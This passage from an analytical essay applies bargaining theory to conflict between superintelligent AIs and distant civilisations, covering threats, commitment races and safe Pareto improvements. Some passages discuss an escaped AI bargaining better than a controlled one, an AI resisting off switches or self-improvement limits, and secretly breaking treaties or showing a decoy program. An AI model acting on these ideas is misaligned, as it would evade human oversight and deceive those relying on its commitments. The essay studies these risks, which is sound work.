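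Dai also concluded that the ability to merge helps make an AI competitive, and that some safety measures would remove that ability. If people can switch an AI off or change its goal, they could undo any promise it makes, so a partner has little reason to rewrite itself in return. An AI under human control might therefore find it harder to make this kind of peace than one that had escaped.

How easily two AIs could merge depends on how they are built. Merging is simplest if each AI's goal is written in a separate part of its program, where the other AI can read it and combine it with its own. In an AI built from a neural network, the goal might be so mixed in with the rest of the network that even the AI could not isolate it. Such AIs could still design a successor and gradually hand their resources over to it, but they would first have to describe their own goals correctly.

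### When the two sides predict different things

A fixed mix of goals is not the best bargain if the two sides have different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the mathematician Andrew Critch (2017) studied which ways of running a machine shared by two parties are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one party without being worse for the other. A fixed weighting of their goals is enough if both parties hold the same beliefs, but otherwise the weights have to shift over time towards whoever has predicted the machine's observations better.

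Critch's example is a robot that has to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour. No fixed weighting of their interests can produce it.

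The robot can produce it by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot saw. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favour. The robot gives Alice everything whenever she has more than two thirds of the weight, so it does so here.

Such bets could quickly shift influence between the red and blue AIs. Suppose they start with equal weights, and ten times in a row the red AI gave a 60 per cent chance to what happened while the blue AI gave it 40 per cent. The ratio of their weights is then 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, and the blue AI's goal has less than 2 per cent of the influence. The blue AI would have agreed to these bets in advance because it expected to win them. A merger therefore ends the conflict between the two AIs but does not guarantee that both colours will survive.

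Critch assumed that each side knows exactly what the other believes and has already accounted for it. Civilisations in two different galaxies, which see each other millions of years late, would know far less. A side with private knowledge might trade it for a larger weight, but Critch had no procedure for such a trade. His result also doesn't ensure that both sides prefer the deal to war. A deal that gives one side everything is still Pareto optimal, since any change would make that side worse off. Critch also noted that each side might exaggerate how well it would do without a deal in order to get a higher weight. He was thinking mainly of nations or companies that might own an AI together. MIRI, the research institute where he worked, hoped that better ways of settling their disagreements would give AI developers more reason to cooperate instead of racing.

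His result also suggests a way to avoid war when both sides are too confident to agree on how to divide the matter. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects only 0.52 from a war. They could instead simulate the war and let the winner take everything, which each would value at 0.65. The loser would have reason to accept the result if the simulation convinced it that it would also lose the real war. But both sides would have to reveal their weapons to build an accurate simulation.

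### Arming before the talks

If shares follow strength, each side has a reason to arm before it negotiates. Suppose the AI's share equals its fraction of all the weapons on both sides, and that each side pays for its weapons out of the same kind of matter it is bargaining over. If the AI spends *a* on weapons and the Andromedans spend *b*, the AI ends up with

*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

The arms race stops when each side has spent 0.25, because neither can then do better by spending more or less. They divide the matter evenly, as they could have done without weapons, but arming has used up half of its value and each side is left with 0.25. In this example, preparing for the talks wastes more than twice as much as the war that destroyed a fifth.

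The reply is that the two sides can also bargain to avoid an arms race. They can work out what each could build and divide the matter as if both had built it. Since the race would leave each side with 0.25, both should prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.25 and 0.75. This range is wider than the original because an arms race would waste more than the war.

This works only if the two sides negotiate before they arm. But the AI may arm long before it meets another civilisation, as a precaution. Even if it noticed the Andromedans early and proposed a limit at once, it would wait at least five million years for an answer, and would have strong reason to build weapons in the meantime. By the time talks began, both sides would already have built their arsenals, so a deal could save only the resources needed to replace them.

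The agreement also has to hold afterwards, and in this model the temptation to cheat is extreme. If neither side has any weapons, one that secretly builds a small arsenal can demand everything, because the other is unarmed.

Threats cause a similar problem. Alexander warned that a losing superintelligence might destroy the universe by setting off vacuum decay, but a less drastic threat would be enough to change the terms of a deal. Suppose the Andromedans could ensure that, if they lost, the AI would capture only 0.4 of the disputed matter instead of 0.8. At even odds, the AI would then expect 0.2 from war, so the Andromedans could offer it as little as that. Both sides therefore have reason to prepare ways of ruining what they might lose. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to ignore threats made only to get a better deal, but they would have to be able to recognise such threats.

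Powell identified a case where bargaining over arms may fail even though both sides know everything relevant. If neither side trusts the other to stay disarmed, both must maintain guards for as long as peace lasts, while a war might remove the need for them. Suppose the two equal sides each hold half the matter and use a fraction *g* of it to guard against each other. Peace is then worth 0.5(1 − *g*) to each. War is still worth 0.4, since the winner would no longer need the guards. If guarding takes more than a fifth of what each side has, both do better to fight.

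This matters more for an AI that plans over billions of years than for a human government, because the AI compares all the resources that guards would use in the future with the one-time losses of a war. Strong defences help by reducing the resources needed for guarding, and a merger would make guards between the two sides unnecessary. The AI also has less reason to fight if others might attack the winner, because it would still need guards after a victory. If it still needed half the guards, war would be the better choice only if guarding took more than a third of what each side had.

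## Aims that concern what other civilisations do

A border settles a dispute only if neither side cares what happens beyond it. The paperclip AI almost meets this condition. It would like the steel in Andromeda to become paperclips, but if it can't have the steel, it does not mind whether the Andromedans make staples from it or leave it in the ground. An AI that wants paperclips and also wants there to be no staples anywhere would rather see the steel destroyed than made into staples. Dividing space equally would not settle its dispute with the Andromedans, because they could fill their half with staples.

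Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and keep them in their back gardens. A liberal society would treat this as their own business, even if everyone else thought it a waste. Carlsmith notes that many theories of value leave less room for such tolerance, because they apply to the whole world, including every garden. In his sense even the plain paperclip maximiser meddles, since it wants everyone's steel to be paperclips. But for bargaining it matters more whether the AI would be better off if the other side's share did not exist.

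### How dislike narrows the bargaining range

The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, shrinks as the AI's dislike grows. As before, the disputed steel is worth 1 in total, the AI wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *c* of the steel. The AI values each unit of its own steel at 1 and each unit the Andromedans hold at −*k*, because they will make staples from it. The Andromedans care only about their own share. If the AI gets a share *x* in peace, the result is worth

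*x* − *k*(1 − *x*) = (1 + *k*)*x* − *k*

to it. In a war, the winner takes the 1 − *c* that survives, so the AI expects

*p*(1 − *c*) − *k*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*)[(1 + *k*)*p* − *k*].

Peace is better for the AI if the value of peace exceeds the value of war, which means that

*x* > *p*(1 − *c*) + *ck*/(1 + *k*).

The Andromedans have the same limit as before. They prefer peace if *x* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), which equals *p*(1 − *c*) + *c*. Subtracting the AI's limit from theirs gives the width of the range:

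*c* − *ck*/(1 + *k*) = *c*/(1 + *k*).

For a war at even odds that would destroy a fifth of the steel, the results are:

| Dislike of the other side's share, *k* | Shares for the AI that both prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.02 |

The top of the range stays the same because the Andromedans have no new reason to give way. The bottom rises because the war would destroy some steel that the AI would be glad to lose. It also takes less overconfidence to eliminate a narrow range. If *k* is 9, no acceptable split remains once each side overrates its chance of winning by more than 1.25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points if *k* is 0.

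If an AI has no use for steel and only wants fewer staples, no division of the steel is better than war for both sides. War would destroy a fifth of the steel, so at even odds the Andromedans can expect to end up with 0.4 of the original amount. They will not accept less than that in a treaty, and the AI will not let them have more. Because the AI doesn't value the steel that war would destroy, avoiding war creates no gain for the two sides to share.

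This result assumes that the Andromedans have only steel to lose. If they would also lose lives that they value as much as 0.1 of the steel, they would accept a share of 0.3 to avoid the war, and any share between 0.3 and 0.4 would suit both sides. So even an AI that only hates staples can bargain with people who also care about something else.

An AI can care how much its neighbour has without objecting to anything the neighbour does. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mention people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a cosmic rival has. Economists call these positional goods, because their value depends on what others have. If an AI wanted the largest possible lead over Andromeda in steel, each unit the Andromedans gained would be as bad for it as losing a unit of its own, so its *k* would be 1.

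The Andromedans may feel the same way about the AI. If they value each unit of the AI's steel at −*m*, the width becomes

*c*(1 − *km*)/[(1 + *k*)(1 + *m*)].

The range of splits that both sides prefer to war disappears when *km* reaches 1. Two rivals who each want only to be further ahead of the other have *k* = *m* = 1, so they have no such split, however much the war would destroy. If each dislikes the other's share more than it likes its own, and each is equally likely to win a war, both would rather leave the disputed steel in the ground than divide it or fight over it.

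An AI that likes what its neighbours do has a negative *k*. If it values their share half as much as its own, *k* is −0.5 and the range in the example doubles to 0.4.

### A ruler who would end all suffering

In moral philosophy, the best-known example of an agent that only wants to get rid of something it dislikes comes from an argument about suffering. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all, rather than the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle implies that the ruler ought to use it. Smart thought using it would be obviously wicked, and offered the case as an objection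 to the principle. According to Simon Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in Swedish in 1955, against a view of his own.

Smart argued that Popper's other principles, against tyranny and intolerance, would not forbid the ruler to act. We oppose even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, he said, but this ruler would leave no one to suffer it. Many practical reasons for restraint would also not apply to an AI that could end all life at once, because it would not have to fear resentment or revenge.

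An AI with this aim wants no territory for itself, and would object to the Andromedans keeping any, because somebody there would suffer. So it would gain nothing from agreeing a border. It might still accept a different deal, because a war against a well-prepared galaxy would cause suffering and could fail, whereas Smart imagined a weapon that kills painlessly and is certain to work. Suppose the Andromedans will suffer 100 units if the AI leaves them alone, and a war would cause 20 units of suffering and have a 90 per cent chance of ending all life in Andromeda. The AI would then expect a war to lead to 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 units. If the Andromedans offered to cure almost every cause of pain and reduce their suffering to 5 units, the AI should accept. With Smart's weapon it would refuse, because using the weapon would reduce the suffering to zero.

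The AI's choice therefore depends on its weapons as well as its aim. Vacuum decay, if anyone could trigger it, would come closest to what Smart imagined. It would also destroy the AI, but that would not deter an AI with this aim.

Smart thought that ordinary utilitarianism, which tries to maximise happiness, avoids the problem because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. But Carlsmith argued that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would also have reason to kill everyone, to use their atoms to produce pleasure more efficiently. This seems right, but an AI that maximised pleasure would still be easier to bargain with. It would value the Andromedans' happiness, so its *k* would be below zero if they were happy on balance.

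### Three species that find one another intolerable

In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story Yudkowsky wrote to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct, the civilisations do not compete for matter. A human spaceship meets two alien species near an exploded star. All three species have their own networks of worlds, and none wants the others' territory.

The opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, introduces the Babyeaters. A parent may have a hundred children and eat nearly all of them, at an age when they can think, talk and beg for their lives. The Babyeaters could have altered themselves to have one child each, but chose not to because they regard the killing as a noble sacrifice. The humans want to rescue the children. Then the Superhappies arrive. They have abolished pain among themselves and share the feelings of everyone they meet. They are as appalled by humans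 letting their children feel pain as the humans are by the Babyeaters eating theirs.

The Superhappies propose merging the three civilisations' aims, with compensation. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious. Humans and Superhappies would start doing the same, which would make their civilisations better by Babyeater standards. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and unhappy love, while the Superhappies would gain a sense of humour and make art that humans enjoy. The human commander says this is more than his side had planned to offer the Babyeaters.

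The offer looks generous, but it compensates the Babyeaters only if they would rather have it than what they give up. The Superhappies expect them to refuse, and when they do, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeaters' ship and prepare to impose the change by force. They can do this because they are much stronger. The crew estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans, and the Superhappies' ship is growing fast enough to split in two every 35 hours. If the two sides had been equally strong, the Superhappies would have had to find terms that the Babyeaters preferred to war.

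Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the terms, although a quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn of them. In the other, the crew cut the only known route to the other human worlds by blowing up the star of a human colony with 15 billion inhabitants, who have less than four hours to evacuate. This separation gives the humans most of what they want, which is to stay as they are. Distance can protect a civilisation in this way from neighbours who detest its conduct, but it doesn't satisfy neighbours like the Superhappies, because human children are still in pain and are now out of their reach.

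The humans have the same difficulty with an earlier plan to blow up the star where the three species met. This would have protected humanity, but it would also have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters and left the children to be eaten.

Carlsmith pointed out that Yudkowsky chose aliens who torment children rather than aliens who waste resources. Liberal societies also cross boundaries to stop abuse, so readers who sympathise with a rescue in Yudkowsky's story would not necessarily invade over anything they disliked. If humans found a civilisation that felt no suffering and spent everything on paperclips, Carlsmith thought they should mostly leave it alone. He argued that the more kinds of difference people accept as grounds for force, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values. For a civilisation with human-like aims, *k* might therefore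 be large for a few practices and zero for the rest, and a treaty would have to deal only with those few. The AI that hates staples objects to only one thing, but it has nothing like liberal tolerance to limit what it will do to prevent it.

### Paying the other side to stop

Wiblin's suggestion that an attacker might end a practice more cheaply by trade than by war works best when the practice matters little to those who follow it. The calculations above assumed that the Andromedans would make staples from whatever steel they held. Suppose instead that they could use it for something else and lose only a fraction *s* of its value to them. They expect 0.4 from war, so they will give up staples if their share of the steel is at least

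0.4/(1 − *s*).

If *s* is 5 per cent, this comes to about 0.42. For an AI with *k* = 1, war is worth nothing on balance, because the staples it expects the Andromedans to make cancel out the steel it expects to win. It therefore prefers a ban on staples to war if it gets any steel. Both sides will accept any share for the AI between zero and 0.58, whereas without a ban they would accept only shares between 0.50 and 0.60. The ban widens the range because the AI gains far more from it than the Andromedans lose.

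MacAskill and Moorhouse call such an exchange "moral trade" when someone makes it to improve the world. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so he agrees to recycle if she stops dropping litter. They also think a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better. They expect superintelligent negotiators to find many such trades that people now miss.

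Trade becomes harder the more the practice matters to the civilisation asked to give it up. In the example, if giving up staples would remove more than 60 per cent of the value of the Andromedans' steel, the AI could not compensate them even with all of the disputed steel. It could add steel from its other holdings, but a staple maximiser has no use for steel that it can't make into staples. The Babyeaters are in much the same position. Their word for "good" means eating children, so the Superhappies were asking them to give up what they valued most.

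Sometimes the two sides can change the practice instead of ending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build one society of beings who are both blissful and wise. The Superhappies try the same thing with their plan for children who are not yet conscious. The plan would remove what the Superhappies hate, but also what made the killing a sacrifice. The AI and the Andromedans might have more success if the Andromedans wanted something to hold paper together and the AI's definition of a staple allowed another design.

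Two sides with similar interests may have less to trade than two with nothing in common. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected each of them to gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other. By the same reasoning, an AI devoted to paperclips should find it easier to reach a deal with a civilisation devoted to music than with one devoted to staples.

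So far the AI has disliked staples in proportion to their number. If it instead wants none to exist, a single factory is as bad as a galaxy full of them, and only a complete ban would satisfy it. It would give up a great deal for such a ban, but it would also need to inspect every workshop in Andromeda. This aim might also make the AI harmless. If it became certain that someone beyond its reach was making staples, it could no longer succeed, and it would have no reason to fight Andromeda over them.

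### Threats

If an agent will give others resources to stop doing something it hates, they have a reason to start doing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse described this problem with an example in which Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether Bob agrees or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met.

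The Andromedans could do the same to an AI with *k* = 9. Suppose each side holds half the steel, and the Andromedans have no interest in staples but threaten to turn 0.05 of all the steel into staples, using their own share. For the AI, that would be as bad as losing 0.45. If it believed them, it would be better off handing over any amount up to 0.45, which is nearly everything it has, than letting them carry out the threat. The plain paperclip AI would hand over nothing, because it doesn't care what the Andromedans make.

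A civilisation that cares about others is easier to extort than one that cares only about its own paperclips. The paperclip AI could threaten to create suffering unless a compassionate neighbour gave up resources, and the neighbour would have no similar threat to make in return. The human crew in *Three Worlds Collide* could have tried something like this, though nobody in the story does. The Superhappies badly wanted to save the Babyeaters' children, so the humans might have threatened to cut off the route to the Babyeaters unless the Superhappies left humanity alone.

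The AI therefore has to distinguish people who make staples because they like them from people who make them to be paid for stopping. Distance helps a little, because if the AI announces that it hates staples, any staple-making it sees in Andromeda over the next five million years must have begun for some reason other than extortion, unless the Andromedans had already guessed its aim. But the AI can't buy a ban without revealing what it wants to ban, which tells every potential extortionist what to threaten. It could vow never to give in, though the Andromedans might already have vowed to carry out the threat.

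MacAskill and Moorhouse thought threats might destroy most of the value of the future, though they did not give a single figure. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones or take fewer resources to produce, so carrying out threats could do enormous damage with a small fraction of all resources. For example, if threats turned a tenth of all matter into what an agent with *k* = 9 hates, that would cancel the value of the other nine tenths to the agent, even if it owned all of them. If carrying out threats used a large fraction of all resources, most of the value could be lost even on views that do not give bad things extra weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that in the worst cases the outcome could be worse than extinction.

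The losses could be severe even if nobody carried out a threat. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse were not sure that a legal system could solve this, because the parties might not all agree to one that reliably prevented threats, and it might not last. They said they had not studied the subject in depth. Little has been published on it, partly because researchers worry that drawing attention to threats will make them more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse still thought preventing threats was worth a great deal of effort, even if it required sacrifices.

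## Why a deal could still fail

Two sides can both prefer a deal to a war and still end up fighting. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton asked how this could happen between rational agents. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Leaving aside some unlikely cases, Clifton found three causes: the sides hide information about how a war would go, they cannot commit to keeping the peace, or they make demands that turn out to be incompatible. Superintelligent AIs should be better than people at proving facts about themselves and at keeping promises, but Clifton doubted that this would always be enough to prevent conflict.

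### Hidden strength

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the disputed matter. The AI knows whether its chance of winning is 50 or 90 per cent, but the Andromedans don't. A weak AI expects 0.4 from war and will settle for that, while a strong one expects 0.72. If the Andromedans offer 0.72, they are sure of peace and keep 0.28. If they offer 0.4, they keep 0.6 when the AI is weak, but a strong AI will fight, and they can then expect only 0.08. With a probability *s* that the AI is strong, the low offer is worth

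0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.08*s*,

which is more than 0.28 if *s* is below about 62 per cent. If the Andromedans put *s* at 30 per cent, they will make the low offer and accept a 30 per cent risk of war. They have made no mistake, so being cleverer would not help them unless it let them find out how strong the AI is.

A strong AI would like to tell the Andromedans that it is strong, but a weak one would make the same claim. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) shows that if the two sides hide only what they would get without a deal, a rule that always produces agreement cannot give more to a side with a better alternative. The result holds under conditions that include dividing something both sides value in proportion to its quantity. Under such a rule, a weak AI never has to fight, so it risks nothing by claiming to be strong. To be sure of peace, the Andromedans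 have to offer every AI as much as they would offer a strong one.

Other civilisations could concede less if the AI could prove its strength. A strong AI would then show its weapons, and any AI that refused would reveal that it was weak. But *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where even a strong side keeps its secrets. A country has a weak point in one of two places. Its enemy will not attack either place on a guess, because a wrong guess loses more than a right one gains. Inspectors assessing the country's army would also learn where the weak point was. The country therefore refuses the inspection, its enemy offers too little, and they go to war.

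An inspection thorough enough to prove that Andromeda was hard to conquer might also reveal to the AI where to aim. This problem is especially severe for Millidge's ideal defender, which survives by being hard to find.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which a side reveals its secrets only to someone who has already committed not to misuse them. For example, the inspectors might commit to using what they learn only to set the odds of a lottery that replaces the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents who can make such commitments, and can verify what the others disclose, always have an equilibrium in which they waste nothing. Two AIs might disclose information this way by putting copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other's code and send out only what both sides had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send anything else, the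 box would delete its contents.

It isn't obvious where the box should be. If it is in Andromeda, the AI has to trust Andromedan hardware. If it is halfway between the galaxies, copies travelling at 90 per cent of light speed take 1.4 million years to get there, and their report takes another 1.25 million years to get home. By then, its information about the other side's forces would be about 2.6 million years old.

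Clifton also suggested that some civilisations may be too complicated to disclose how willing they are to fight. That might depend on so many details that nobody could discover it without running simulations that take a lot of computation. This is less of a problem for an AI with a narrow aim. Once the Andromedans know that the AI wants only paperclips, and know its chances in a war, they can work out fairly easily what it would accept.

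In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expected hidden information to make a deal between people and AIs harder too. He considered AIs about as powerful as humanity, because bargaining models aren't much use for a war as one-sided as people against ants. Scores on the tests people use to measure AIs don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war against AIs before. Biological weapons may be useless against machines. AIs and people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and leaders who think of AIs as permanently docile may think they can't lose.

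Goldstein therefore recommended war games, better tests of the abilities that matter in war, and more research into how AIs make decisions. Two mature superintelligences that knew the same physics would probably disagree less, but they would have no earlier war to learn from.

### When one side is about to become stronger

Suppose neither side is hiding anything. The AI's chance of winning is 0.5 today but will be 0.9 once it has built up its forces, and war would destroy a fifth of the disputed matter. If the Andromedans fight now, they expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If they wait, a war will be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to them, and the AI can then demand everything above that. It may offer them half today, but it will have a reason to break the agreement when it is stronger. So they attack, and each side expects 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would get from an even split, which is why the AI would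 gladly bind itself to that split if it could.

The AI could try to compensate them in advance. Let *w* be the part of the matter's total value that its owners will enjoy before the balance changes. Even if the AI lets the Andromedans have all of that part, peace is worth only

*w* + 0.08(1 − *w*)

to them, which reaches 0.4 only if *w* is at least 35 per cent. For civilisations that plan over billions of years, the time before the change is probably a tiny part of the future, so the AI has far too little to offer. Human governments, which care more about the next few years, are in a better position to buy time in this way.

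Small changes are easier to compensate for. If waiting would only reduce what the Andromedans expect from war from 0.4 to 0.39, *w* would have to be just 1.6 per cent. This fits Goldstein's view, based on later work by Fearon, that sudden changes in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. He thought AIs were especially likely to cause sudden changes, because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers train larger systems and because AIs may improve themselves. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent such a change.

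Some agreements themselves shift the balance of power. Suppose people and an AI negotiate over whether it may improve itself, or whether people may keep an off switch. Whoever gives way will be weaker in the next negotiation, so even a compromise may not last. The same could happen if the Andromedans gave the AI stars in exchange for peace, since it could use them to power more lasers.

Goldstein proposed limiting how fast AIs improve and preventing them from improving one another. This would remove the problem if both sides could check that the limits held, but accepting them would be another promise that an AI might later want to break. Rapid improvement is less of a threat to mature galaxies than to civilisations that are still growing.

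### Programs that cooperate with each other

The AI might solve the problem by rewriting itself to keep to the even split even when it could win a war, but the Andromedans would have to be able to tell that it had done so. In work from 2004 that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, Moshe Tennenholtz imagined a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise betrays. If both submit this program, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to another program, because the other side's program would then betray.

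Civilisations from different galaxies are very unlikely to write identical programs by chance. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a more flexible program. With a small probability *ε*, it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further. Every program above it in the chain then cooperates. If *ε* is 1 per cent, this takes about a hundred levels on average.

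A program that always betrays does badly against this one. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side, mutual betrayal 1, and betraying a cooperator 5, the betrayer can expect 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, while a program that cooperates gets 3. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the method to cases where the programs must also decide whether to reveal secrets.

The Andromedans still have to know that the program they have read is the one in control. DiGiovanni and Clifton called this an obstacle even for AIs that can exchange code easily. The AI could send a program that would keep the deal while a different program commanded its fleet. Inspectors might examine the machines themselves if both sides were on the same planet, but a radio message carries only the code. A neural network's commitments may also be as hard to pick out as its goals, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubted that AIs developed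 separately would understand each other's commitments unless their makers had planned for it.

The promise also has to bind whatever the AI builds later. Over millions of years it will probably replace itself many times and send out colonies that make their own decisions. If one of these successors is free to attack, the AI's own restraint gives other civilisations little protection. Merging aims is a better solution than a list of forbidden acts, because a successor that wants both red and blue paperclips has a reason to build later successors that want both too.

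AIs may not be able to do any of this early in their history. Clifton pointed out that they might learn to start destructive wars before they learn to design successors that others can trust. Even an AI that knew how to design them might delay if the work took long enough for a rival to get ahead.

### A breach nobody sees for millions of years

Suppose the AI signs a treaty and then starts arming in secret. Even if the Andromedans can detect this from home, a laser beam fired in reply can't reach the AI until at least five million years after it starts arming.

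This might not matter if cheating brought only a temporary gain. Five million years is only 0.05 per cent of ten billion, so an AI that expected a long and beneficial peace would have little reason to risk it. But a long head start could shift the balance of power permanently. If it raised the AI's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, the AI would probably be too strong for the Andromedans by the time they tried to punish it.

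Strong defences would make cheating less tempting, but a treaty would then achieve little beyond saving the matter both sides use for guards. They can rely least on that kind of agreement, because reducing their guards would make both of them easier to attack.

If AIs become better at keeping commitments, matters could get worse at first, because an AI that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Clifton warned that this could encourage AIs to make more threats, and that the threats they carried out could cause more losses than better treaties prevented.

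### Racing to make the first demand

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver can still steer. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences may get into a similar race to commit first. Such an agent, like the paperclip AI, will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will give in to threats it believes, so it has a reason to commit itself before the other side does.

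Suppose war would destroy four fifths of the matter, so that at even odds each side expects only 0.1 from fighting. Each can lock in a demand for 60 per cent or stay flexible. If one locks in its demand, a flexible opponent accepts the other 40 per cent. If both are flexible they share equally, and if both lock in their demands they fight. With a probability *q* that the other side locks in its demand, doing so is worth

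0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*,

and staying flexible is worth

0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q*.

Locking in a demand is better if *q*, the chance that the other side also locks in, is below 25 per cent. If each side puts that chance at 20 per cent, both will lock in and they will have to fight. Unlike the sides in a Hobbesian trap, they fight because each expected the other to be reasonable and not lock in.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a similar example. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60 per cent of something, before either can check what the other has done. The delay might be short for two AIs on Earth, but between the Milky Way and Andromeda it is at least 2.5 million years, so both sides have much longer in which to lock in incompatible demands. The AI could add an escape clause that drops its demand if the Andromedans have locked in theirs. But if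 they expect such a clause, they have more reason to lock in their demand, so the AI may decide not to include one.

Even two AIs that want only a fair deal could end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, each commits to punish anyone who bullies it, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose a war would leave both sides with nothing, the AI values a share *x* at *x*, and the Andromedans value their share at its square root. The Nash solution gives the AI 66.7 per cent and the Andromedans 33.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the AI 61.8 per cent and the Andromedans 38.2. If the AI insists on the first and the Andromedans on the second, their claims add up to 104.9 per cent, and they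 fight a war that destroys everything because they disagree about 4.9 per cent of it.

Kokotajlo argued that even a superintelligence may commit itself this rashly, while it still understands the situation poorly. It would want to think longer, but every delay gives others time to commit themselves first. People seldom fight ruinous wars over threats, but he thought AIs might behave differently. Few people can bind themselves for life, while an AI might do so by altering its code, and AIs may care less about their reputation if they don't expect to meet many others of similar power. He was not certain that the problem is large. I am inclined to give more weight to his point about delay, because an AI that has seen the danger may still be unable to make the other side wait.

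Distance does not necessarily end the race. Kokotajlo stressed that what counts is which of the other side's commitments an agent already knows about when it makes its own, not who commits first by the clock. An AI that could simulate the Andromedans accurately might predict their demand without waiting for a message, and then give in to it. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an AI could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster.

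### Making a failed negotiation less destructive

If the two sides can't be sure of agreeing, they can still try to make disagreement less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how they bargain that leaves both sides at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. They can accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair, or even on what would have happened without it.

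One version uses a simulated war as a fallback. The two sides make the same demands as before and accept the simulation's result only if the talks fail. In the example where both lock in a demand for 60 per cent, each would expect 0.5 from deadlock instead of 0.1, because the simulation destroys nothing.

A safer deadlock encourages tougher demands. With the simulation in place, locking in a demand is worth 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, which is always 0.1 more than staying flexible. An AI that relied on the simulation would always demand 60 per cent, and would be in a real war if the other side turned out not to accept simulations. DiGiovanni therefore wants each side to bargain as if the war would be real, but he has not settled how strict this condition should be. For example, an AI might demand 60 per cent whether or not its opponent takes part, yet have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known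 from the start that the opponent would refuse.

The fallback can also be a less destructive war. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree to fight for control without the device if the talks fail.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces them to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. The AI that hates staples could give itself an equally strong, or very slightly stronger, dislike of something harmless, such as computer simulations of clouds. An extortionist would then do at least as well by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening to make staples. If the AI refused to give in, the extortionist would simulate clouds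 instead of making staples. The AI should make this change before it decides how to bargain. Otherwise it might make reckless demands, knowing that only clouds were at stake.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments can help in a version of Chicken. The table gives the values for the two players, first without an agreement and then with one.

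| | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
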